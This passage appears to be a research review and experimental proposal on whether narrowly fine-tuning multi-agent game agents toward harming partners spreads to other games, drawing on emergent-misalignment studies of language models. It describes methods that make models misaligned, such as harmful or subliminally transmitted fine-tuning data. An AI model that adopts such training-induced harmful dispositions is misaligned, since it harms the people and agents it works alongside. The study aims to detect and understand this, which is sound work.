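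A contest based on Melting Pot shows how easily a score can hide an agent's social tendencies. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the entries, which the organizers had tested on 51 new scenarios. They modeled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each of seven social abilities, such as reciprocity. Each factor is the entry's level of that ability, θ, if the scenario requires it, and otherwise a general success rate, ρ, which is the same for all abilities. An entry with a ρ of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6 would have an expected score of 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario that requires none of the abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 in one that requires only reciprocity.

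Higher-scoring entries mostly had higher ρ. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity or following conventions. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game. Researchers could fit this model to an agent before and after narrow fine-tuning. A fall in ρ would suggest lost skill, while a fall in several values of θ with ρ unchanged would suggest a change in how the agent treats others.

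That only works if each ability has its own scenarios. The contest organizers applied the labels for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism to exactly the same scenarios, so Tešić and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three.

### Newer suites

Studying dispositions requires many independent training runs, which are hard to do in Melting Pot because training is slow. SocialJax runs similar games on GPUs. A billion steps of Coins, a two-player game, take about 3 hours in SocialJax, compared with 150 to 1,300 hours in Melting Pot with standard software.

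SocialJax also has a behavioral measure for each game, such as the amount of river a player cleans. Some of these measures can be misleading. In Commons Harvest, the measure counts the apples left on the map, so an agent that never eats appears perfectly cooperative. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with some altruistic agents. An agent that had forgotten how to collect apples would receive the same high score.

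*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) offers twenty games in which players choose amounts, such as how much to invest, instead of picking from a list of moves. *M3-BENCH* (2026) scores language models on what they do, think and say, but an agent without language can be scored only on what it does.

The newest suite, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), adds hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest, such as which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste. It was tested on eight language models and no agents trained from scratch. When all five players were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, they kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models did. In a group with four other models, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow and explained in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others". Its weights were the same in both groups, so the change in behavior came from its partners.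 A maze agent leaves no notes, so an experimenter who saw only its moves might mistake a reasonable reaction to its partners for a new disposition.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to train agents with different degrees of concern for others. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it means how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express a division of rewards as an angle,

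θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

If an agent earns 6 and the others earn 2 on average, the angle is arctan(2/6), or 18.4 degrees. If the others earn only 0.5, it falls to 4.8 degrees. Each agent has a target angle θ* and learns to maximize

U = r − w|θ* − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0 degrees favors the agent itself, 45 degrees favors equal rewards and 90 degrees favors the others.

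The angle is a risky measure of spillover because it can fall even when an agent takes nothing from the others. If an agent raises its own reward from 6 to 24 while the others still earn 2, its angle falls from 18.4 to 4.8 degrees, but it may just have become better at finding apples. Researchers should therefore report both rewards as well as the angle.

A target of 0 degrees is also harsher than plain selfishness, because the penalty grows whenever the others earn more. The results in *SocialJax* suggest that this penalty lowers returns. In Coins, the return was about 12 with a target of 0 degrees and 39 when agents maximized their own reward. In a game about eating mushrooms, the returns were 6 and 232. Other training settings may explain part of the gap, but an experimenter who wants a selfish agent should probably train it on its own reward alone.

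McKee and colleagues used two games for five players. One was Clean Up, and the other was HarvestPatch, in which a patch of apples dies once someone eats its last apple. In both, players can fire a beam that costs them 1 point and the target 50. For each game, the researchers trained four populations of 30 agents at each of three target angles, and further populations with mixed targets. These are the average group returns, with equality in parentheses (1 means that all agents earned the same):

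| Target angle | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The populations at 90 degrees earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Most agents worked for the others, while a few specialized in collecting the rewards. Agents with identical altruistic targets had thus learned opposite roles. Some would have looked selfish in a test, so a researcher can't assume that an agent's behavior matches the reward it learned from.

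McKee and colleagues then compared individual agents within one mixed population for each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher target angles ate fewer last apples and kept farther from other players. In Clean Up, agents with higher target angles removed more pollution and more often began cleaning while apples were still in view. The same kind of target therefore produced different helpful acts in different games, as a test for a general disposition requires.

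However, no agent played both games, so the results can't show whether making an agent greedier in HarvestPatch would also make it clean less in Clean Up.

### The closest evidence of transfer

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents that don't use language on five Melting Pot games, including Clean Up and a Stag Hunt, and tests them on a sixth. It examines how well agents adapt to new partners and tasks, but doesn't test whether making them selfish in one game affects their behavior in another.

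Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained selfish and prosocial agents and tested them with different partners. The agents negotiated over six clauses of a contract by exchanging strings of six bits, one for each clause. Selfish agents received their own score as a reward, while prosocial agents received theirs only if the deal was good for both sides. A selfish agent trained against a prosocial one scored 0.73 on average, and its partner scored 0.55. Sunder and colleagues report that the agents behaved consistently with other partners, including people, but every test used the same negotiation game.

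The strongest evidence of transfer between games comes from a language model. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from the Red-Black Game, in which teams of five discuss and then vote on whether to cooperate with another team. They then put 100 copies of the model into Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather and trade sugar and spice to stay alive. The copies completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for copies of the original model, even though both groups had instructions to exploit others.

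This is nearly the opposite of selfish spillover, but language could explain it. The fine-tuning data contained written reasons for cooperating as well as the decision itself. In Sugarscape, the agents make small talk, negotiate in words and keep written beliefs about trust and fairness. The model could carry a principle such as "keep your promises" from one game to the other because it can apply the same words in both, whereas an agent trained only on moves has no such principle to apply.

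Two experiments by Hsing and colleagues show how much the words mattered in the first game. A single fine-tuned agent among four originals raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62%, and only to 38% when it could state its vote but not its reasons. Teams made up only of a model fine-tuned on general reasoning cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 95.6% for teams of the cooperative model, so the content of the training text was responsible for the difference. But the researchers don't report a version of Sugarscape in which agents can't talk, which would have been the best test of whether the transfer depends on conversation.

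The two games also have similar incentives, since a Sugarscape agent can agree to a trade and then break its promise. Hsing and colleagues also trained uncooperative agents, one of which cut cooperation in a group of LLaMA models from 62% to 13%, but this was again in the Red-Black Game. It is still unknown, even for language models, whether training in selfishness transfers as well as training in cooperation does.

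### A proposed set of games

Existing games could make up most of a test set for agents without language. The design below is an untested proposal.

One network would first learn to play all the games well. Melting Pot agents usually learn a single game each, but most of the games share the same movements and field of view, so a single network should be feasible. This agent should begin as a moderately considerate player, because an agent that is already selfish has little room to get worse. SocialJax includes a suitable method, in which agents share their rewards. Let k be how much a partner's reward counts relative to the agent's own, so that the agent maximizes

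own reward + k × partner's reward.

An agent with a k of 0 is purely selfish, and one with a negative k gains when its partner loses. With a k of 0.75, groups in Coins, Mushrooms and a mining game earned almost as much as with the best setting.

The narrow fine-tuning would teach an agent in Commons Harvest to drive a partner away from the apples with a beam that temporarily removes whoever it hits. In several Melting Pot scenarios, players can protect the orchard by firing at visitors who strip the trees, so firing can benefit the group. The partner here would therefore be scripted to always leave enough apples for the rest to regrow, so that firing at it would only deprive it of food. A control agent could learn to fire at partners who do strip the trees.

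The other games would then test forms of selfishness or aggression that require different actions:

| Game | Harmful conduct | Scripted partner |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking the partner's coins | Collects only its own coins |
| Daycare | Withholding help | A child who keeps reaching for fruit that is too high |
| Commons Harvest: Closed, without beams | Blocking the only door to the apples | Waits outside and would leave apples to regrow |
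| HarvestPatch | Punishing without cause | Never fires or eats a last apple |
| Clean Up | Eating without cleaning | Cleans enough for some apples to grow |

Two of these games need changes. In Daycare, a hungry child eventually has a tantrum, during which the parent can't earn anything. Even a selfish parent would help to avoid this, so the experimenters should remove the penalty. In Clean Up, the partners should clean enough for some apples to grow but leave some useful cleaning for the agent. If they do all the necessary work, as in one of the Melting Pot scenarios, the best thing an agent can do for the group is eat. If they do too little for any apples to grow, even a selfish agent has to clean.

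A sixth game, Coop Mining, would test for behavior that selfishness can't explain. A player can mine iron alone for 1 point, or mine gold with one other player for 8 points each. If the partner always goes for gold, a selfish player would help mine it too, because that earns more points.

### Separating selfishness from hostility

The payoffs in these games make it possible to distinguish an agent that ignores its partner's interests from one that wants to do harm. In Coins, taking a partner's coin earns 1 point and costs the partner 2. Counting only these immediate rewards, an agent should take the coin if

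1 − 2k > 0,

which means a k below 0.5. The reward-sharing results in SocialJax fit this roughly. The return in Coins was 39 with a k of 0, 93 with 0.25 and 162 with 0.5, and hardly rose after that.

Firing the beam in HarvestPatch takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from its partner. If the partner poses no threat, firing is worthwhile only when −1 − 50k is above zero, where k is the weight the agent gives to the partner's reward. This requires k to be below −0.02, so a merely selfish agent (k = 0) should not fire. In the experiments by McKee and colleagues, selfish populations fired often at the start of training and then learned to stop. Refusing to mine gold with a willing partner makes sense only if k is below −0.875, which would be extreme hostility.

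An agent that had become selfish but not aggressive could therefore take coins and neglect the river. If it also gave up reward to hurt a harmless partner, its training would have had a broader effect. Real agents won't follow these thresholds exactly, since they also learn habits and make mistakes, but the order in which the harmful acts appear should still be informative.

### Exposing false positives

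The most likely false positive is an agent that has only learned to press the attack button too often. Fine-tuning rewards the agent for firing the beam, so it may press the same button in every game, which would look like aggression in HarvestPatch. Researchers could test for this habit by making the same button clean the river in Clean Up. An agent with the habit would then clean more than before, so it would appear aggressive in HarvestPatch and generous in Clean Up. Coins has no beam, so the habit couldn't raise the number of coins the agent takes.

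The expected results differ enough to tell the main explanations apart:

| What fine-tuning changed | Coins | Clean Up | HarvestPatch | Coop Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less concern for others | Takes more of the partner's | Cleans less | Rarely fires | Still mines gold |
| Hostility | Takes more of the partner's | Cleans less | Fires at the partner | Mines gold unless very hostile |
| A habit of pressing the button | No change | Presses the cleaning button more | Fires even with no one nearby | Depends on the button for mining |
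| Lost skill | Collects fewer of its own | Cleans less | Fires or moves erratically | Earns less of everything |

Researchers could also measure aim directly in HarvestPatch, as

P(fire | partner in range) − P(fire | nobody in range).

Suppose an agent fires in 30% of steps when its partner is in range and 28% when nobody is. The difference is only 2 points, so the agent is probably firing out of habit. If it fires in only 3% of steps when nobody is in range, the difference is 27 points, and the agent is responding to something in front of it. It could be responding to any moving object, so some trials should replace the partner with a rolling barrel.

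Researchers should run similar checks in the other games. An agent that stands in a doorway may be lost rather than blocking its partner, so researchers should record how often it stands there when the room is empty or the partner is absent. A parent agent that ignores the child may no longer know how to pick fruit from tall trees, which researchers can check by looking at whether it still picks that fruit for itself. In Coins, an agent may collect everything because it no longer distinguishes the two colors. Researchers could test this with extra trials in which one color is worthless to both players. If the agent avoids that color, it can still tell the two apart.

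Aggression can also be useful in a particular game, so an agent may fire at others without having an aggressive disposition. Some test games should therefore make aggression pointless, for example by giving the players unlimited food or placing the partner behind glass. An agent that fires only when it can gain food is pursuing the goal it learned in Commons Harvest. That goal less easily explains an agent that keeps firing even when this lowers its reward, and that prefers to shoot a partner rather than a barrel.

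### Making sure a game can register a change

A game can also miss a real change. The SocialJax results for agents with different target angles show how much games vary in sensitivity:

| Game | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

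Lowering an agent's concern for others from the equivalent of 67.5 degrees to 45 would greatly reduce the return in Commons Harvest but hardly affect it in Coins. A further drop to 0 degrees would have a large effect in Coins but little in Commons Harvest. The agent's disposition might therefore have changed in general even if fine-tuning changed its behavior in only one of these games.

Before the experiment, researchers should therefore train reference agents with several values of k and record how often each commits the harmful act in every game. They could then adapt the formula of Domingues and colleagues and measure the shift as

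(h′ − h) / (h_selfish − h),

where h and h′ are the rates of harmful acts before and after fine-tuning, and h_selfish is the rate for a reference agent with a k of 0. An agent that took 5% of its partner's coins before and 35% after, when the selfish agent takes 80%, has a shift of 0.4. A game in which the selfish reference agent behaves almost like the considerate one can't detect selfishness and should be left out. HarvestPatch needs a reference agent with a negative k, since selfishness alone gives no reason to fire there.

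The same games could test agents that learn by imitation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that Clean Up is a social dilemma for human players as well as for trained agents. Researchers could therefore record many people playing the whole set of games, clone an agent from the recordings, and test whether it uses a demonstrator variable.

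## How a decisive experiment could be built

An agent cloned from human players might become harmful in many games after narrow fine-tuning because it had learned what ruthless players are like, or simply because it uses the same features in different games. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare agents trained on data containing stable characters with agents trained on the same behavior without them. The proposed design below combines parts of existing experiments. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run it.

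### The same recordings in two versions

The demonstrators would be computer programs that play the multi-agent games described above. They would all play equally well but differ in how often they harm a partner when they have the chance. Suppose one program in five is ruthless and takes 60% of these chances in every game, while the rest are considerate and take 10% (all results and rates for the proposed experiment are invented). The average across all programs is then 20% in every game.

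Each training recording would be a session of several consecutive games, with no label identifying the player. In the consistent version, one demonstrator would play the whole session. To make the shuffled version, researchers would cut the sessions between games and exchange the pieces, so that a different demonstrator plays each game. Both versions would contain every piece exactly once, so the same situations and actions would occur equally often. But conduct in one game would help predict conduct in the next only in the consistent version. The arithmetic experiment of Joshi and colleagues made a similar comparison, though without fine-tuning.

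Researchers should check that the networks have learned this difference before fine-tuning them. If a player has one chance to harm a partner in the first game and takes it, the probability that this player is ruthless rises from 20% to 60%. A network trained on the consistent version should then predict that the player will take 40% of the chances to do harm in the next game, while one trained on the shuffled version should still predict 20%.

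Shuffling might still leave signs of a demonstrator's character. If ruthless demonstrators also moved faster in every game, a network could learn one feature for fast players and use it to predict harm in all the games, even without seeing the same player in two games of a session. The programs should therefore have the same speed and habits of movement. To check this, researchers could delete the harmful acts and test whether any method, including crude ones, can still match pieces by the same kind of demonstrator. Kang and Narasimhan tried a crude method that only counts how often 64 typical combinations of state and action occur, and it identified 11.9% of Formula 1 drivers, compared with 19.0% for their own method.

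Some spillover in the shuffled version would not be surprising, since it also occurred in Askin and colleagues' symbol network, where the data had no lasting demonstrators. One possible cause is a round of training that suppresses harm everywhere at once, so the proposed experiment should not include one. Harm should be uncommon only because most demonstrators are considerate.

### Harmful fine-tuning and three controls

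Researchers would make four copies of each pretrained network. They would fine-tune one on recordings from a single game, in which the player fires a beam to drive a harmless partner away from the apples. Each recording should show three such acts, which together raise the probability that the player is ruthless from 20% to 98%. Fine-tuning should then strongly favor imitating the ruthless demonstrators over changing how the network models considerate ones in that game.

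The second copy would be fine-tuned on an equal amount of ordinary play from the same game. This control matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's behavior. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on false answers to questions that people often get wrong, its share of truthful answers fell from 39.0% to 9.8%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary trivia questions lowered it to 24.4%, so half of the fall might have occurred without any false answers. With a different set of harmless questions, the share hardly changed (37.8%). The ordinary play should include ruthless and considerate demonstrators in their original proportions, because using only considerate ones could make the control less harmful and exaggerate the spillover.

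The main measure in the proposed experiment should also be the harmful acts the agent commits, with action probabilities as a supplement. Nadaf found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, but harmless data from four domains raised it almost as much, by 115.2. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% of the answers were misaligned after the harmful data and only 1.0% after the harmless data.

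The third copy would learn the same actions in an innocent context, like the security-class control but without words. In its recordings, the partner is standing on burning ground, and the beam pushes it to safety. The button presses would match those in the harmful recordings exactly. The pretraining data must also contain burning ground, and ruthless and considerate demonstrators must fire equally often when a partner stands on it, so that firing there is no evidence about who is playing. Some tests should include burning ground, since a model can learn to misbehave only when it encounters cues from its training.

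The fourth copy would lose as much skill as the harmful one without learning to harm anyone. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment after fine-tuning may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. Researchers could train the fourth copy on the ordinary recordings with some movements replaced by random, harmless ones, and stop training when its score in solo games had fallen as much as the harmful copy's. The other three copies should have the same learning rate and number of updates, because researchers often overlook such settings when they make claims about the effects of training data.

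All the recordings should come from the demonstrator programs, not from another fine-tuned copy of the network, because even harmless-looking recordings from a harmful agent might pass on its tendencies. In a separate experiment, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers to math problems written by misaligned copies of the same model. This raised its rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 25.6%.

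### Calculating spillover

Let H be the share of chances to harm a partner that the harmful copy takes in games outside its fine-tuning, and C the same share for a control copy. Spillover is

S = (H after − H before) − (C after − C before).

The starting rates are equal when both copies come from one network, but researchers should still report them, because an agent that already harms its partner often has less room to get worse. Every test should begin a fresh session, so that the agent cannot take its cue from earlier moves. The results might be:

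| Fine-tuning data | Consistent demonstrators | Shuffled demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | 20% → 41% | 20% → 29% |
| Ordinary play | 20% → 22% | 20% → 22% |
| Same actions, innocent context | 20% → 25% | 20% → 25% |
| Matched loss of skill | 20% → 24% | 20% → 23% |

The innocent context should be the main control, because it matches the harmful data most closely. Spillover is then 21 − 5 = 16 points with consistent demonstrators and 9 − 5 = 4 points with shuffled ones. The 12-point difference is the spillover that depends on stable characters in the pretraining data.

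### How many networks to train

Each network pretrained from its own random weights counts as one run and provides one value of S. Results from a small number of runs can be very misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) trained ten agents on a simulated running task, varying only the random seed, and split them into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms with five runs each. Two statistical tests both found a significant difference, although the algorithms perform equally well.

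To compare the consistent and shuffled versions, the number of networks needed for each is about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of S between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of size δ. If δ equals one standard deviation, n is 15.7, or about 16 networks per version.

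Detecting smaller differences requires many more networks, because halving δ quadruples n. If σ were 12 points, 16 networks per version would be enough to detect the 12-point difference above, but a 6-point difference would require 63. Researchers could estimate σ from a pilot study.

Testing each game separately also requires more runs, because every additional test adds another chance of a false positive. One remedy that Colas and colleagues describe is to divide the 5% limit by the number of tests. With five games, the limit for each would be 1%, and n would rise to about 24. Using average harm across the games as the main result and treating individual games as secondary would take fewer runs.

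### Finding a demonstrator direction

Researchers should look for a demonstrator variable before fine-tuning and store the result, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. They should run the network twice on the same stretch of a second game, once after a ruthless player's first game and once after a considerate player's. Averaging the difference in activations over many sessions and scaling it to unit length gives a direction u. Because the second game is identical both times, the difference can come only from the earlier play. To check that u isn't specific to certain games, they should fit it on half of the games and test it on the rest.

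After fine-tuning, movement along this direction is

m = u · (h̄ after − h̄ before) / ‖d‖,

where h̄ is the average activation vector at the start of fresh sessions in the test games. A value of 1 would mean that the network had moved as far as the distance between a considerate and a ruthless player. If the wider character account is right, m should be larger in the harmful copy than in the controls.

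Another method starts from the fine-tuned network and requires no knowledge of the demonstrators. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran language models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding such an average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. They also gave the results to an AI investigator that could send the models five prompts. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but no information about activations.

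With a game-playing agent, researchers could average the change over ordinary recordings from the test games and measure how closely the average points along u. They couldn't translate the average change into words, but they could add it to the original network and observe what the agent does.

The change might mostly reflect the setting of the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting. When they restored the original activations along these directions, two of three models predicted unrelated text better. Subtracting the change in the innocent-context copy would remove much of what the two datasets share, such as the orchard and the beam.

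They also found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Mixed data would be more realistic, but recordings from other games would directly train the agent to keep its earlier behavior in those games. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on good answers from almost any single combination of topic and task undid most misalignment. The main experiment should therefore use unmixed data, with a mixed version as a supplement.

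### Testing whether the direction matters

To test whether a demonstrator variable causes spillover, researchers have to intervene on the variable and measure what happens to the agent's behavior. A probe alone cannot prove causation, because the network may not use the information the probe detects, and fine-tuning may change that information only as a side effect.

One intervention would prevent fine-tuning from moving the network along u. If h_old and h_new are the activations of the original and fine-tuned networks on the same recording, the fine-tuned network would continue its computation with

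h′ = h_new + u (u · h_old − u · h_new).

Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a replacement of this kind after training to measure the effect of their traces. Using it throughout fine-tuning would let the agent keep its original representation of ruthless and considerate players, whereas Nadaf's deletion of the persona subspace may not have preserved the original representation. If the agent still learned to fire at its partner but no longer caused extra harm in other games, the demonstrator variable would be the likely cause of the spillover.

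The intervention should change activations, not weight updates. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight updates instead, the misalignment rate only fell from 26.7% to 26.6%. If spillover remained after an intervention on the activations, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned the same trait along another direction. Nadaf cites Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who found that this happened when training penalized trait directions.

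The reverse intervention adds multiples of u to the original network. If the network uses this direction to represent ruthlessness, harm should increase in every game where ruthless and considerate demonstrators behave differently.

Both interventions need comparison directions. Directions chosen at random are a weak comparison, because a network may make almost no use of them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues instead used the difference between a model's activations at two random places in chat data. The comparison directions should also account for as much of the variation in activations as u does. Nadaf's random subspace had the right number of dimensions but was not matched for variation.

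### A rival prediction

The main rival to the demonstrator direction is the distance measure that Li and colleagues used to predict misalignment in language models. The experiment should include games for which the two give different predictions. One could be a berry orchard that looks almost the same as the apple orchard, but where all demonstrators fire at a harmless partner 20% of the time. If similar processing causes the spread, harm should increase sharply there. If the demonstrator variable causes it, harm should increase more in a game that looks quite different but where ruthless players behave worse than others, such as one about blocking a doorway.

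Across many test situations, researchers could fit

change in harm = a + b × gap + c × distance,

where the gap is the difference between the ruthless and considerate demonstrators' rates of harm in that situation. A positive b would support the demonstrator explanation, and a negative c would support the explanation based on similar processing. With shuffled demonstrators, b should be close to zero. Researchers should choose the layer for measuring distance in advance. Li and colleagues reported results for the layer with the best correlation, although the pattern also appeared in many others.

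Researchers might also make a prediction from the first step of fine-tuning. In Nadaf's experiment, the calculated effect of this step on each group of questions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training later produced. But it mostly predicted how easily answers to those questions change under any training, so researchers should subtract the effect calculated for a first step of training on the innocent-context data.

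### Cost, scale and null results

A network like that of Askin and colleagues would be a reasonable starting point. It has 124 million parameters and learned from 15,000 batches of 64 sequences, each 256 tokens long, or about 246 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training it requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about half an hour on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ per second. Sessions that cover several games would be longer. At 4,096 tokens per session, training would take at least eight hours for each network and a few hundred hours for 32 networks. Fine-tuning should add little time, since ten updates were enough for the symbol network.

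Researchers should repeat the experiment with larger networks, because emergent misalignment in language models grows with model size. If spillover also grew with size in these agents, researchers could learn little about large robot policies from a weak result in the smallest network. A positive result would also have limits, because programmed demonstrators have much simpler characters than people and narrow fine-tuning differs from most of the training that developers do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that broad training for chat left little or no readable trace, and warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

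A null result would be informative only if it ruled out effects large enough to matter. As Colas and colleagues explain, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With 16 networks and a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for average spillover would extend about 6.4 points either way. An observed average of 1 point would therefore rule out spillover of 12 points but not of 5. Before the experiment, researchers should decide the largest effect they would treat as negligible.

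The experimenters should also confirm that the agents learned the narrow harmful act, that the networks trained on the consistent version can infer ruthlessness in one game from conduct in another, and that adding u to the original network increases harm in the test games. If all these checks succeed but fine-tuning produces no spillover, the network had a usable demonstrator variable that fine-tuning did not change. That would be much stronger evidence than a null result from an agent that never learned to recognize its demonstrators.

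The table below shows what the main outcomes would mean. Here the character account is the wider version, which includes characters learned from behavior.

| Outcome | Character account | Shared-computation account |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover only with consistent demonstrators, and holding u fixed prevents it | Strong support; characters don't have to come from text | Similar processing alone is not enough |
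| Equal spillover in both versions | Stable characters are unnecessary in these agents | Strong support, especially if distance predicts the spread |
| Spillover in both, but more with consistent demonstrators | Characters add to the effect | Explains the spillover that remains after shuffling |
| Spillover only with shuffled demonstrators | Contrary to its prediction | Not predicted either; the data may contain an error |
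| Harm rises equally after harmful and innocent-context training | No support | May explain the spread of a habit, but not of harm in particular |
| No spillover in either version, and all checks succeed | Evidence against it at this scale; characters learned from text could still matter | The games may rely on mostly separate features |
| No spillover, and a check fails | No conclusion | No conclusion |
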